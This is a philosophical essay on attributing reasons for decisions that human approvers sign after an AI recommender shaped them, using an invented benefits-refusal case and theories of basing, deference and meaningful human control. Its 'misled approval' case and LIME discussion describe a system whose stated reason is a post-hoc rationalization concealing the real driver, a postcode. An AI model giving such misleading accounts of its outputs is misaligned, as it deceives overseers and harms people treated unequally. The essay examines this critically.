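# Attributing reasons for human-approved decisions that an AI system influenced

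## Decisions, approvers and the kinds of reason

When an official or manager approves a recommendation that an AI system shaped, the decision is made in that person's name, but the reasoning behind it may have come from elsewhere. Attributing reasons for the decision means working out which considerations it rested on, who or what supplied them, and what the people affected should be told about them. Philosophers of action have long studied what it is to act for a reason, and courts have rules for superiors who sign what a subordinate wrote. Both developed their distinctions without software in mind, and much of the difficulty lies in applying them to decisions that an AI system influenced.

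In an invented case, a man applies for a housing benefit that is open only to people below an income limit. His bank statements show £600 arriving on the first of every month. He did not declare it, and it puts him over the limit. The benefits agency runs every file through an AI system, the recommender, which returns "grant" or "refuse" with a reason and a draft letter. Only a benefits officer can decide the claim. She is the approver, and her signature turns a recommendation into a decision. The system recommends refusal, she signs, and the man gets a letter explaining in one sentence that undeclared income of £600 a month takes him over the limit.

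Five different histories could lie behind that letter. The file, the outcome, the signature and the wording are the same in all of them.

1. Independent agreement. The officer works through the file before she opens the recommendation. She finds the deposits, adds them to his wages, writes "over the limit, refuse" on her worksheet, and only then sees that the system came out in the same place.
2. Endorsement. She opens the recommendation first and reads the system's reason. She finds the deposits in the bank statements, redoes the sum, looks for an innocent explanation, finds none, and accepts the reason.
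3. Deference. She sees "refuse" and does not look at why. She knows that senior staff once rechecked a hundred of the system's past recommendations and agreed with 97 of them, and she signs on the strength of that.
4. Unread approval. His file is one of forty in her queue late in the afternoon. She selects all forty and clicks "approve". If a colleague asked her the next day, she could not say whether she had refused him.
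5. Misled approval. She does everything she did under endorsement, in good faith. But the deposits had nothing to do with the system's output, which turned on the man's postcode. With the same deposits and an address across the river, the system would have returned "grant"; with his own address and no deposits, still "refuse". A second program wrote the reason afterwards, by searching the file for something that would support a refusal.

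In the first four versions, the system's output depended on the deposits. The same five versions would arise if the recommender were a person, such as a junior colleague who pasted the file into a chatbot and submitted the answer as his own memo.

No agency would knowingly buy a program as crude as the second one under misled approval, but real tools have a related weakness. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes how LIME, a leading tool, explains the decisions of a loan model too complex for anyone to read. Given Steve, whom the model turned down, LIME builds a simple linear model that would also have turned him down, and offers that model's weights as the explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a linear model that matches the complex one for one applicant cannot match it everywhere. LIME does try to imitate the original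 model on similar applicants, but the paper still calls the result a rationalization.

### Justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons

Someone who asks "Why did you refuse him?" could be asking for quite different things. Maria Alvarez sets out the usual vocabulary for distinguishing them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action* (2016), which she and Jonathan Way revised in 2024.

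A justifying reason (philosophers mostly say "normative reason") is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way, a phrase the entry adopts from T. M. Scanlon. On the majority view, only facts can do this. If the £600 is not income, it does not support a refusal, whatever anyone believes about it. A justifying reason can also be outweighed. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. A justifying reason can exist without anyone knowing about it, so the deposits count in favour of refusing the claim even if nobody opens the bank statements.

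A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which a person acted. In this report, "the basis" of a decision means the motivating reason. The entry's example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a justifying reason to introduce it, and an honest Chancellor acts for that reason. A corrupt Chancellor introduces the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The same justifying reason is available to her, but she does not act on it.

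Explanatory reasons are the widest class and include any fact that helps explain why someone did something. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but she was faithful, so it doesn't justify the killing. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful does explain the killing, and so does his jealousy. But as Alvarez argued in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, jealousy is not something he weighs in favour of killing her.

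In the benefits case, the justifying reason is the same in all five versions, because the deposits put the man over the limit. The officer's motivating reason varies. Under independent agreement, endorsement and misled approval, she refuses him because of the deposits. Under deference, her reason is that the system is usually right, which is a fact about the system and would apply equally to any other file. Under unread approval, she clicks to clear the queue, but it is hard to find any reason for which she refused this man. The explanatory reasons include all of these, as well as the size of the queue, the agency's choice of software, the past decisions from which the system learned and, under misled approval, the postcode.

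If the £600 was instead a brother repaying a loan, it was never income. Under endorsement, the officer's motivating reason is then unchanged, but the justifying reason is gone. She may still have an excuse. The earlier entry takes this contrast between justification and excuse from J. L. Austin and applies it to a host who unknowingly serves guests a poisoned cake. Serving it was wrong, but he may not be to blame. Philosophers also disagree about what a motivating reason is. Donald Davidson took it to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief, that cause the action. Most philosophers now say that it is what the agent believes. On their view, the officer acted on the supposed fact that the man had extra income, and her believing it is an explanatory reason.

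Babic and colleagues argue, roughly, that affected people need only the justifying reason, which would simplify matters a great deal if true. In their example, an algorithm has placed Tom low in a queue for kidneys. On their view, he is owed a moral case for his place, based on factors such as need and likely success, but has no further claim to know what led the algorithm to place him there. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not ask what the judge was actually thinking.

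For the man refused housing benefit, that standard would give the same answer in all five versions. Under misled approval this is hard to accept, since a neighbour across the river with identical deposits gets the benefit. Babic and colleagues can reply that they also ask whether the overall pattern of outcomes is justifiable, and a pattern of refusals by postcode would probably fail that test. But an auditor would need thousands of files to see the pattern, and the claimant has only his own letter. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, so they concede that what actually moved the decision sometimes matters.

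### Four questions about one refusal

Disputes about AI-assisted decisions tend to mix up four questions: who had the authority to decide, whose reasoning the decision was based on, what caused the outcome, and who is to blame or liable if the decision was wrong.

The officer's authority to refuse a claim comes from a statute or a delegation, and she has it however carelessly she uses it. The basis of her decision depends on what she relied on, and philosophers disagree about what relying on something involves. Causation concerns what would have had to be different for the man to get his benefit. Blame also depends on what people knew, what they could have found out and whose job it was to look. Someone can be legally liable without being to blame, since a legislature may make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault.

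| Version | Authority | Basis of the refusal | What the outcome turned on | Who might be to blame for a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Officer | Deposits, on her own reading | Deposits | Officer |
| Endorsement | Officer | Deposits, on the system's reasoning, which she checked | Deposits, which the system brought to her notice | Officer; perhaps the system's developer |
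| Deference | Officer | The system's track record | The recommendation | Officer, if her trust was careless; agency, if it told her to trust |
| Unread approval | Officer | Nothing about this claimant | The recommendation | Officer, for not reading; agency, for the queue |
| Misled approval | Officer | Deposits, as the stated reason presented them | Postcode, and probably also the deposits that survived her check | Developer or agency; possibly nobody |

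The table is provisional, and its entries for basis and causation are the most open to argument. Still, independent agreement is the only case in which every entry traces back to the officer. Under misled approval, she has the authority and has reasoned carefully, but the postcode determined the recommendation, and any fault may lie with the system's supplier. If nobody at the supplier could have foreseen the problem either, there may be no one to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

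Hiring is a less contrived example of how the people with authority over a decision may not be its cause. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a process in which an AI system ranks the applicants and a selection panel works from the ranking. The panel exercises real judgement, but only over applicants above a threshold. The rest are rejected without any human having looked at them. An excluded applicant who asks for the panel's reasons is asking people who had the authority to hire and may have reasoned well about other candidates, but who never considered this one.

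People's ordinary judgements of cause and blame do not follow these distinctions very closely. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had participants judge scenarios in which an AI tells a human to make money by hacking bank accounts and the human does it, and compared them with scenarios that reverse the roles. The results fit earlier findings that people attribute more causality to whoever carries out the act, and a 2021 finding by Stuart and Kneer that people blame a system less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. An approver is both the human and the one who carries out the act, so if these tendencies hold in a benefits office, both would lead people to blame her more, even where the system determined the result.

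People may hold a decision-maker slightly less responsible when the advice came from a person than when it came from a machine. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) used a scale on which higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser and less on the person who followed the advice. For selfish advice, the mean was 37.8 when a human had written it and 35.7 when an AI had. The difference is statistically detectable but very small, and participants did not punish people less for following human advice than for following AI advice. Both experiments examined how onlookers assign responsibility and do not settle how they ought to assign it.

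Researchers also disagree about whether the system itself could deserve blame. Hannah Altehenger and a colleague argue that some AI systems can show a good or bad "quality of will" in their conduct, and can be blameworthy in that sense. Elena Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because their goals depend on the human goals that went into their design.

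### Whether a system can have reasons

There are always reasons why a machine behaves as it does. Constantine Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, divides them into structuring causes, such as the programming, and triggering causes, such as something the machine encountered in its surroundings. But he warns against confusing these with reasons for which something acts. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is the reason why he missed it, but not a reason for which he missed it. On one view, AI systems never act for reasons, and the benefits system's input features and training history fully explain its outputs.

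Joris Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, defends this view for black-box models under both main families of theory about motivating reasons. In the first, a motivating reason is a causal or dispositional state of the agent. Black-box models have many causal states, but Graff finds it unclear how any of them could amount to taking something to count in favour of an output. In the second, giving someone's reason means showing the decision in a positive light from that person's point of view. The explainer must be able to answer further questions about why the consideration seemed to matter, and must assume recognisable concerns and beliefs behind the decision. Graff argues that black-box models do not meet these conditions. He recommends causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely too much on a system.

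In an example of Warren Quinn's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adapts, a man has a brute disposition to turn on radios. He sees nothing in favour of turning them on, so he does not seem to be acting for a reason. A model that returns "refuse" for certain postcodes seems similar.

On the opposing view, considerations can play a role in a system's processing close enough to the one reasons play in ours. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows Daniel Dennett in counting a system as an intentional agent if treating it as one explains its behaviour well. Having mindless parts does not rule this out, because human cells are mindless too. Patrick Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, uses a criterion based on mechanism instead. He holds that learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead through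 possible actions can do something that may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain the systems' outputs by their own practical reasons.

*Against Coercion* (2026) sets a less demanding standard, weak reasons-responsiveness. A system meets it if, in at least one alternative scenario, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. According to the paper, current language models arguably display some of this. However, whether a system meets the standard depends largely on what counts as recognising a reason. The benefits system would return "grant" if someone removed the deposits from the file, but Graff would dispute whether that is recognition or mere sensitivity to an input.

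The main question, then, is what a motivating reason requires. Many philosophers hold that a person who acts for a reason must see the action as good in some way. One standard objection is that animals and small children seem to act for reasons without having the concepts to think of anything as good. If that objection succeeds, an AI system's lack of such attitudes gives Graff's argument less support than it needs. The answer may also depend on the system. On Butlin's criterion, the case that a system acts for reasons is weak for a scoring model that maps a file to a number, and stronger for a system that plans and compares the consequences of granting and refusing.

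*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) leaves open whether explanations of AI outputs should follow the model of human motivating reasons, the model of explanatory reasons, or some new kind of reason fitted to machines. Someone who has to explain the refusal cannot wait for an answer, but a working definition is enough for attribution. A system's reasons are the considerations that made the difference to its output. A consideration is something about the claimant or the claim that the system had as input or worked out from its input. It made the difference if changing it would have changed the recommendation. (Cases where either of two considerations would have been enough alone need a finer test of causation.) A power cut can change an output too, but it is not a consideration about the claim. The training history is an explanatory reason, because it explains why the postcode carries weight.

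Both camps can accept this much, because it is a causal explanation of the sort Graff recommends, and List himself understands an agent's control over its actions in terms of difference-making causes. But "the system's reason" then no longer implies that the system regarded the consideration as counting for or against anything. In the first four versions of the case, the system's reason in this sense is the deposits. Under misled approval it is the postcode, even if nobody who built, bought or used the system thought that an address should count against a claim.

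## What an approver's decision is based on

Like the corrupt Chancellor, the officer can know a good reason for her decision but make it for another, such as wanting to go home at ten to five. Knowing about the deposits is therefore not enough to make them her reason for refusing him. Philosophers call the additional link needed the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason.

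The term comes from epistemology, where it is used to distinguish the good reasons a person merely has from those that help justify what she believes, so most of the literature is about belief. An approver usually has both a belief (that the man is not entitled) and a decision (to refuse him), and the main accounts apply fairly easily to both. They are harder to apply when an officer approves without reading, because the officer then decides without believing anything about the man.

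### Causes, and causes of the wrong kind

The most common account is causal. Its classic statement for actions is the 1963 essay that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In Davidson's pair of a desire and a belief, the desire can be any favourable attitude, including a sense of duty. The officer thinks she ought to refuse claims over the limit, and she believes that refusing this claim would be doing that. But she could have both the attitude and the belief, and refuse the claim, without refusing it for that reason. Davidson argues that when we say she refused the claim because of them, "because" adds causation, so they are her reason only if they caused her to act.

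Davidson argued against the view that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern of rules and purposes, and that causes have nothing to do with it. He discusses a driver who raises his arm while approaching a turn. The driver knows he ought to signal and knows how to, which fits the pattern, but he could still be only waving to a friend. The pattern shows that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that this was why he raised it.

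In the popular version of the account for beliefs, a reason is what keeps a belief in place now, whatever first produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a reason to a rope holding up a hanging plant. The difference between sustaining and original causes matters if the man appeals three months later. Suppose the officer has by then forgotten the deposits and remembers only that she checked the file and that the system agreed with her. On this version, the deposits were her reason for thinking he was not entitled when she refused him, but they no longer are. Some philosophers would say that they still are, because people seem justified in believing that tigers are native to Asia long after forgetting how they learned it. Anyone who asks her for reasons at the appeal should specify whether they mean her reasons at the time of the refusal or her reasons now.

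But causation alone is not enough. In a later essay, Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief would have made sense of letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The same could happen in a benefits office if an officer sees the deposits, is startled because her own brother once went to prison for the same thing, and accidentally clicks "approve".

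David Armstrong had suggested that the events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning about how the action would work. That may deal with the case of a gunman who misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death, but not with the case of the climber, where the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent's own head. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

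Philosophers have since proposed several repairs, mostly to accounts of what a belief is based on. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. If I see Sylvia, get rattled, spill my tea and believe that my leg hurts, seeing Sylvia is too indirect a cause to be a basis for that belief. But this rule also excludes the early steps of a good argument. If Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, McCain has to say that her belief in *t* depends on *p* without being based on it. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks that it supports the belief. John Turri requires that the reason cause the belief in a way that displays one of the person's habits of thought.

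*Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of this literature, rejects Turri's proposal on the grounds that someone might have a bad habit of moving from one thought to another while convinced that the two are unconnected. It recommends a condition close to Ye's but less intellectually demanding. The person must treat considerations of that kind as reasons, and this must be why the consideration explains her belief. She doesn't need the concept of a reason to do this, just as a cat can treat something as prey without having the concept of prey. The survey doesn't analyse the competence involved in treating something as a reason. Its condition seems right for the officer. The deposits are her reason if they move her because she treats undeclared income as counting against a claim, but not if they merely startle her.

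Deviant chains also cause trouble for the working definition of a system's reasons as the considerations that made the difference to its output. Suppose the £600 payments carry a bank reference that the system cannot parse, and it returns "refuse" whenever parsing fails. Deleting the deposits would change the output to "grant", so by the definition they are the system's reason, even though it made no difference that they were income. A tester could discover this by varying the deposits instead of deleting them. If £5 with the same reference still produces "refuse", and £600 with an ordinary reference produces "grant", then the system was responding to the reference. The definition still works if the tester describes the consideration by the feature that made the difference.

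### Reasons that would have been enough

Keith Lehrer published a counterexample to causal accounts in 1971. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that he committed seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer is superstitious, and a card reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then rechecks the evidence and finds a complicated but sound line of reasoning to the same conclusion. But the murders are so horrible that he badly wants the culprit to have been found, and without his faith in the cards, this wish would stop the reasoning from convincing him. Lehrer holds that the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge, even though only the cards cause his belief.

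An approver can be in much the same position. Suppose an officer trusts the system completely. It recommends refusal, and she reads the bank statements and sees that the deposits put the applicant over the limit. But she has grown fond of him, and without the recommendation she would have talked herself out of refusing. An auditor would record an endorsement, because she has checked the reason and accepts that it is a good one. Yet her decision depends on her trust in the recommendation rather than on her check.

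Many philosophers do not share Lehrer's intuition. Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing because, to the extent that he imagines the lawyer's belief resting only on the cards, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows. *Epistemic Reasons II* adds that the example works only if the evidence makes no difference to what the lawyer believes, and that it is then hardly clear that he knows. I think the benefits version supports the critics. If the officer told the man she refused him because of his deposits, she would leave out the only thing that led her to sign.

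Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping a link to causation. On his counterfactual account, a belief rests on whatever causes it in the right way, and also on what Swain calls its pseudo-overdeterminants. Roughly, a reason is a pseudo-overdeterminant of a belief when

- the reason did not cause the belief,
- something else did, and
- if that something else had been absent, while the person had still had both the reason and the belief, the reason would have caused the belief.

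If the lawyer had no faith in the cards but still believed in his client's innocence, he would also have to have lost the wish to see the client guilty. Nothing would then stop the reasoning from convincing him, so on Swain's account his belief is based on the reasoning after all.

Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period. She knows that each can be worked out from the other. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But if she had held both beliefs without taking the measurement, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's test therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length is also based on her belief about the period. A defender of Swain could answer that the student would first have to make a new inference,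 which the test should not allow. That might save the account, but the defender would then have to say which changes in a person's thinking the test may allow.

Tolliver preferred a doxastic account, which explains the basis of a belief by the person's beliefs about her reasons. In its simplest form, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that the reason is a good one for holding it. This implies Lehrer's verdict on the lawyer, but it also counts some beliefs as based on reasons that they aren't based on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him. One day the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, but this doesn't make his belief that it rained yesterday based on his belief in God. The account is also too strict, because young children seem to believe things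 for reasons before they have any thoughts about evidence.

Keith Allen Korcz combines the two approaches. In his view, a belief can be based on a reason either because the reason causes the belief or because the person recognises it as a good reason. In the second case, the recognition must itself come from the reason and the belief. Ezekiel's recognition comes from his leader, so it does not meet this condition. Critics find the combination ad hoc, but Korcz can answer that people take account of reasons in both ways, sometimes by being moved by them and sometimes by reflecting on them.

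Ian Evans (2012), in *The problem of the basing relation*, refines the observation that beliefs "stand or fall with their bases" into a dispositional theory. On such accounts, as Bondy (2017) summarises them in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. This suggests that an auditor could tell the officer that the £600 a month was a brother repaying a loan, and see whether she still wants to refuse. The officer with complete faith in the system would probably still refuse as long as the recommendation stood, in which case the deposits were not her basis.

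The simple version of the test fails when someone has two sufficient reasons. If the officer relies equally on the deposits and on the recommendation, she won't change her mind if she loses only one of them, so she would seem to rely on neither. The remedy is to remove each one separately and then both together. Vahid's *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation* also argues that appeals to dispositions do not exclude deviant causal chains. Even so, the dispositional test seems the most useful of the four for an approver, because a colleague can apply it without tracing what happened in her head.

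Bondy also mentions accounts that appeal to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. On these accounts, an approver's reasons would be easy to collect, but she could rarely be sincerely wrong about them. Experiments in psychology suggest that people often are wrong about their reasons.

### The accounts applied to the refusal

In every version in the following table, the officer knows about the recheck of a hundred past recommendations and thinks it is a good reason to accept a new one. "Record" means the system's record of being right.

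| Version | Causal | Counterfactual (Swain) | Doxastic | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Deposits | Deposits | Deposits | Deposits |
| Endorsement | Deposits | Deposits; also the record, if it would otherwise have moved her | Deposits and record | Deposits, if she would change her mind on learning of a loan |
| Deference | Record | Record | Record | Record |
| Unread approval | Nothing about this man | Possibly the record | Record | Record, if bad news about the system would stop her clicking |
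| Misled approval | As endorsement | As endorsement | As endorsement | As endorsement |

The case of independent agreement is uncontroversial. When the officer wrote "refuse" on her worksheet, she did not know what the system had recommended, so its recommendation could not have been her reason under any theory of what a decision is based on.

Under endorsement, the recommendation led her to look at the bank statements, but that does not make it her reason. If a passer-by points at a fire, I look because of the pointing, but I believe there is a fire because I see it. The counterfactual and doxastic accounts also count the record as part of her basis because she could fall back on it, which seems a mistake if she never relied on it.

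The accounts differ most on unread approval. Davidson argues that a reason can explain an action under one description and not under another. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may, without knowing it, also alert a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one action, but wanting light explains only why he flipped the switch. Similarly, the officer clicks "approve" on forty files to clear the queue. Refusing this man is the same action under another description, and under that description she had no reason for it. On the causal account, then, the refusal has no basis. On the doxastic account, her standing opinion that the system is reliable is enough to turn unread approval into deference, even though it never crossed her mind. That would let any approver acquire a respectable basis for a decision just by thinking well of the software. On the dispositional account,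 it depends on whether she would have stopped clicking on hearing that the system had started to malfunction. If so, she was relying on it without thinking about it.

The accounts in the table do not distinguish misled approval from endorsement. The officer does not know that the postcode played a role, so it cannot be her reason on any of them. They explain what moves a person, but the problem here is what influenced the recommendation. An explanation of the refusal can therefore be seriously incomplete even if it correctly states the basis for the officer's decision.

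### Whose grounds an approver relies on when she defers

When the officer defers to the system, the four accounts agree on the record, but one might still think the officer adopts the system's grounds along with its conclusion. People say things like "the surgery turned you down because of your kidneys" even when the receptionist who made the call knows nothing about the patient's kidneys.

It is hard to maintain that the deposits were the officer's own reason for the refusal. *Epistemic Reasons II* lists, among the proposed conditions on having something as one's reason, that one must represent it in some way, and the deferring officer has no thought about the deposits. Swain allows a belief to rest on the reasons for one's reasons, all the way back along a chain, but every link must be a reason that the same person has or once had. McCain does not allow even that. If Sally's own earlier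 premises are not part of her basis, the premises of a machine the officer consulted can hardly be part of the officer's. The deposits are still an explanatory reason for the refusal, because the recommendation depended on them. The officer's own reasons were that this system recommended refusal and that it is usually right.

What the approver should do with any reasons of her own is a separate question. Suppose she sees a letter in the file saying that the £600 is a loan repayment. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski would, in the right circumstances, have her set it aside. Raz developed his theory of authority for law and politics in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

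1. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
2. It has authority over someone if she would comply better with those reasons by following its directives than by trying to work out for herself what the reasons require.
3. Its directive therefore replaces those reasons in her deliberation. It does not go onto the scales beside them.

Arbitration illustrates the last step. The arbitrator has already weighed the merits of each side, so if the parties weighed the decision alongside the merits, they would count the merits twice. If they reopened the merits whenever they disagreed with the decision, using an arbitrator would be pointless.

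In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski applies the idea to belief. She argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out myself, the authority's belief replaces my other reasons on the question. Weighing the authority's view against my own reasons would bring my less reliable judgement back in.

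An invented example shows why always following the system is attractive. Suppose the system is right in 97 cases out of 100, the officer working alone is right in 85, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 choices between granting and refusing, they would disagree 1,710 times, and the system would be right in 1,455 of those. The officer would get 9,700 decisions right by always following the system, about 9,100 by following her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, and 8,500 by following it in all of them.

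On the rival total-evidence view, an expert's verdict is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, and one should believe whatever all the evidence together supports. Jennifer Lackey, who argues that we should treat experts as advisers, makes two main objections to pre-emption. The first is about outrageous claims. If an expert I trust tells me something monstrous, I should be able to reject it because it is monstrous, but on the pre-emption view I can no longer use my reasons for thinking so. The second is about predatory experts, who exploit the trust their expertise earns them. A patient whose doctor abuses her under the pretence of treatment may have every sign that something is wrong, but pre-emption would require her to set those signs aside in favour of the doctor's word when she most needs them.

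Defenders of pre-emption can reply that the verdict replaces only reasons about the question itself, not reasons for or against treating someone as an authority. If the system recommends recovering £40,000 from a man who has received £900, the officer may then conclude that it is broken. But she reaches that conclusion by comparing its answer with the file, which is the kind of reasoning she was supposed to have put aside. Thomas Grundmann instead accepts that we should rarely reject an expert's judgement merely because it seems outrageous, since many true expert claims sound absurd to outsiders. This argument has some force for physics but much less for a benefits officer, who is not an outsider to her own files.

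The figures above show that the officer does worse if she gives her own judgement too much weight, but not that the right weight is always zero. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,710 disagreements she has a paper document that nobody scanned into the system, and that she is right in 180 of these. If she overrides the system in those 200 cases and follows it in all the others, she gets 9,860 decisions right, which is more than if she always followed it.

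A careful defender of pre-emption can accept this, because for Raz a directive replaces only the reasons it was meant to reflect, and the recommendation cannot reflect a letter the system never received. In practice, then, the two views nearly agree that the officer should act on what the system missed without reweighing what it weighed competently. To do this she has to know what went into the recommendation, which the deferring officer does not check.

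### Whether an approver needs the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues argued in 2022, from a widely held condition on responsibility, that an approver often needs access to the system's reasons to be morally responsible for her decision at all. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses their main example, in which Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects an applicant called April because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited and Herbert reasonably believes that it is free of such problems.

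1. A person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter.
2. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. Without access to the system's reasons, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.
3. So he is not directly responsible for discriminating against her.

This is Davidson's point about the prowler applied to blame. Baum and colleagues add a second argument, about disagreement. Herbert has gone through the applications himself and put April in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons. The system leaves her out. It may be biased, or its choice may reflect a tendency for people with her particular strengths to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does will be arbitrary, and he can't direct his decision towards hiring the best person. The recommendation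 therefore adds nothing when the human and the system agree, and when they disagree and the human's reasons are inconclusive, an unexplained recommendation undermines the responsibility he was there to bear.

Baum and colleagues conclude that the system should give its reasons, including how strong they were and what role each one played. They think it is often not enough to state only what would have changed the result. In one variation, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and the system would have recommended her if not for the bribe. From this alone, Herbert can't tell whether the bribe counted against April or only cancelled the credit for her degree. He might agree with the system in one case but not the other.

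The loan letter produces the same kind of disagreement in the benefits office. The officer reads it and thinks the claim should be granted, but the system returns "refuse". The system may not have had access to the letter, in which case its output and her judgment were based on different information. Or it may have processed the letter but given it little weight because the payments began a year before the date of the loan. If the officer can find out which, she can settle the matter quickly, which is a strong argument for giving her the system's reasons.

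The argument gives weaker support to the claim that the officer cannot be responsible without the system's reasons. Without them, her choice need not be arbitrary. If she knows that the system is right in 85% of their disagreements, following it is a sensible policy, whatever its reasons. Baum and colleagues rule this out in their example, where Herbert cannot tell from his evidence about the system's reliability and about April whether he or the system is more likely to be right. Only some disagreements are like this. When the officer and the system independently reach the same answer, the agency can be more confident in it than if only one had, and the officer is fully responsible without having seen any explanation.

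The argument about knowledge is stronger. An officer can reasonably defer to a system that relies on postcodes and still have no way of knowing that she is treating people differently by address. But if she approves a decision without reading the file, her ignorance is her own doing, because she could have opened it with one click. Baum and colleagues allow for this kind of indirect responsibility, in which a person is at fault for failing to find out.

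The argument also requires the explanation to be accurate, as misled approval shows. The officer in that case has checked a stated reason, but she is no better placed to know about the postcode than Herbert was to know about the bias. Baum and colleagues say that an explanation should report the information that actually contributed to the recommendation. But they also accept that for complex models, the explanation may have to come from a simpler stand-in model, as LIME's explanations do. If the simpler model misses the postcode, the officer will feel more responsible than she is. Kozlovski adds that when a system combines thousands of variables that each contribute very little, there may be no short list of main reasons to report, and singling some out could mislead her. He also quotes Santoni de Sio's view that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility.

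### Whose reasons the whole system tracks

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have a rival approach that requires less of the individual approver. In 2018 they developed a philosophical account of "meaningful human control", a phrase they took from the debate over autonomous weapons. On their account, a system, meaning the whole arrangement of people, software and rules, is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

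The tracking condition requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski explains that both conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of individual responsibility. In that theory, the process that leads to a person's action must respond to reasons and be the person's own.

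Judging the five versions by tracking gives quite different results from judging them by basing. In the first four, the refusal depends on the deposits, so the benefits office responds to the fact that matters, even under unread approval, where the officer has no reason for refusing the man. These four differ when the deposits have an innocent explanation. Under independent agreement and endorsement, the officer might find the loan letter. Under deference and unread approval, the office responds to the letter only if the software does. Misled approval fails the tracking test outright. The officer's check would probably stop a refusal the file didn't support, but nothing in the process would make the office treat the man and his neighbour across the river alike.

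For an agency designing a process, tracking is a better guide than the basing relation because it focuses on whether the right facts can change the outcome. But it does not explain why the approver herself refused the man, since an office could track every relevant reason even if its approver were asleep. The tracing condition is meant to prevent this, but the person who satisfies it might be a manager who has never seen the man's file.

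The account also has to settle which human reasons count. Kozlovski examines three proposals.

- Herman Veluwenkamp would have systems track only justifying reasons. But then a self-driving car might refuse to take a gambler to the casino, which seems to be none of its business.
- Another group would draw moral boundaries around a system in advance, so that a car stays off people's lawns and does not evaluate its passenger's destination.
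- Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale from proximal (a driver's wish to take the wheel now) to distal (safety, or the law). The system acts on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. When Lucy asks to drive, the car lets her, and when she fails to brake for an obstruction, it takes control back.

Kozlovski objects that all three assume the reasons, once identified, will determine what to do. Kozlovski thinks they often don't, and calls this reasons underdetermination. In an example of Raz's, someone is choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and it usually does not. A system could avoid underdetermination by assigning every reason a number, but it would have to invent a unit of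 measurement that the values themselves may not have.

An income limit hardly raises this problem, since a claimant is either over it or not. But the same agency might have one emergency flat and two families who need it, one with a sick child and the other facing eviction on Friday. There may be no fact about which family has the stronger claim, yet the system will still rank one of them first. A defender of the tracking account could say that the system only has to avoid options that the reasons rule out. That seems a fair reading, and either ranking would then pass. But the account then doesn't determine what the system should do, or whose choice it was.

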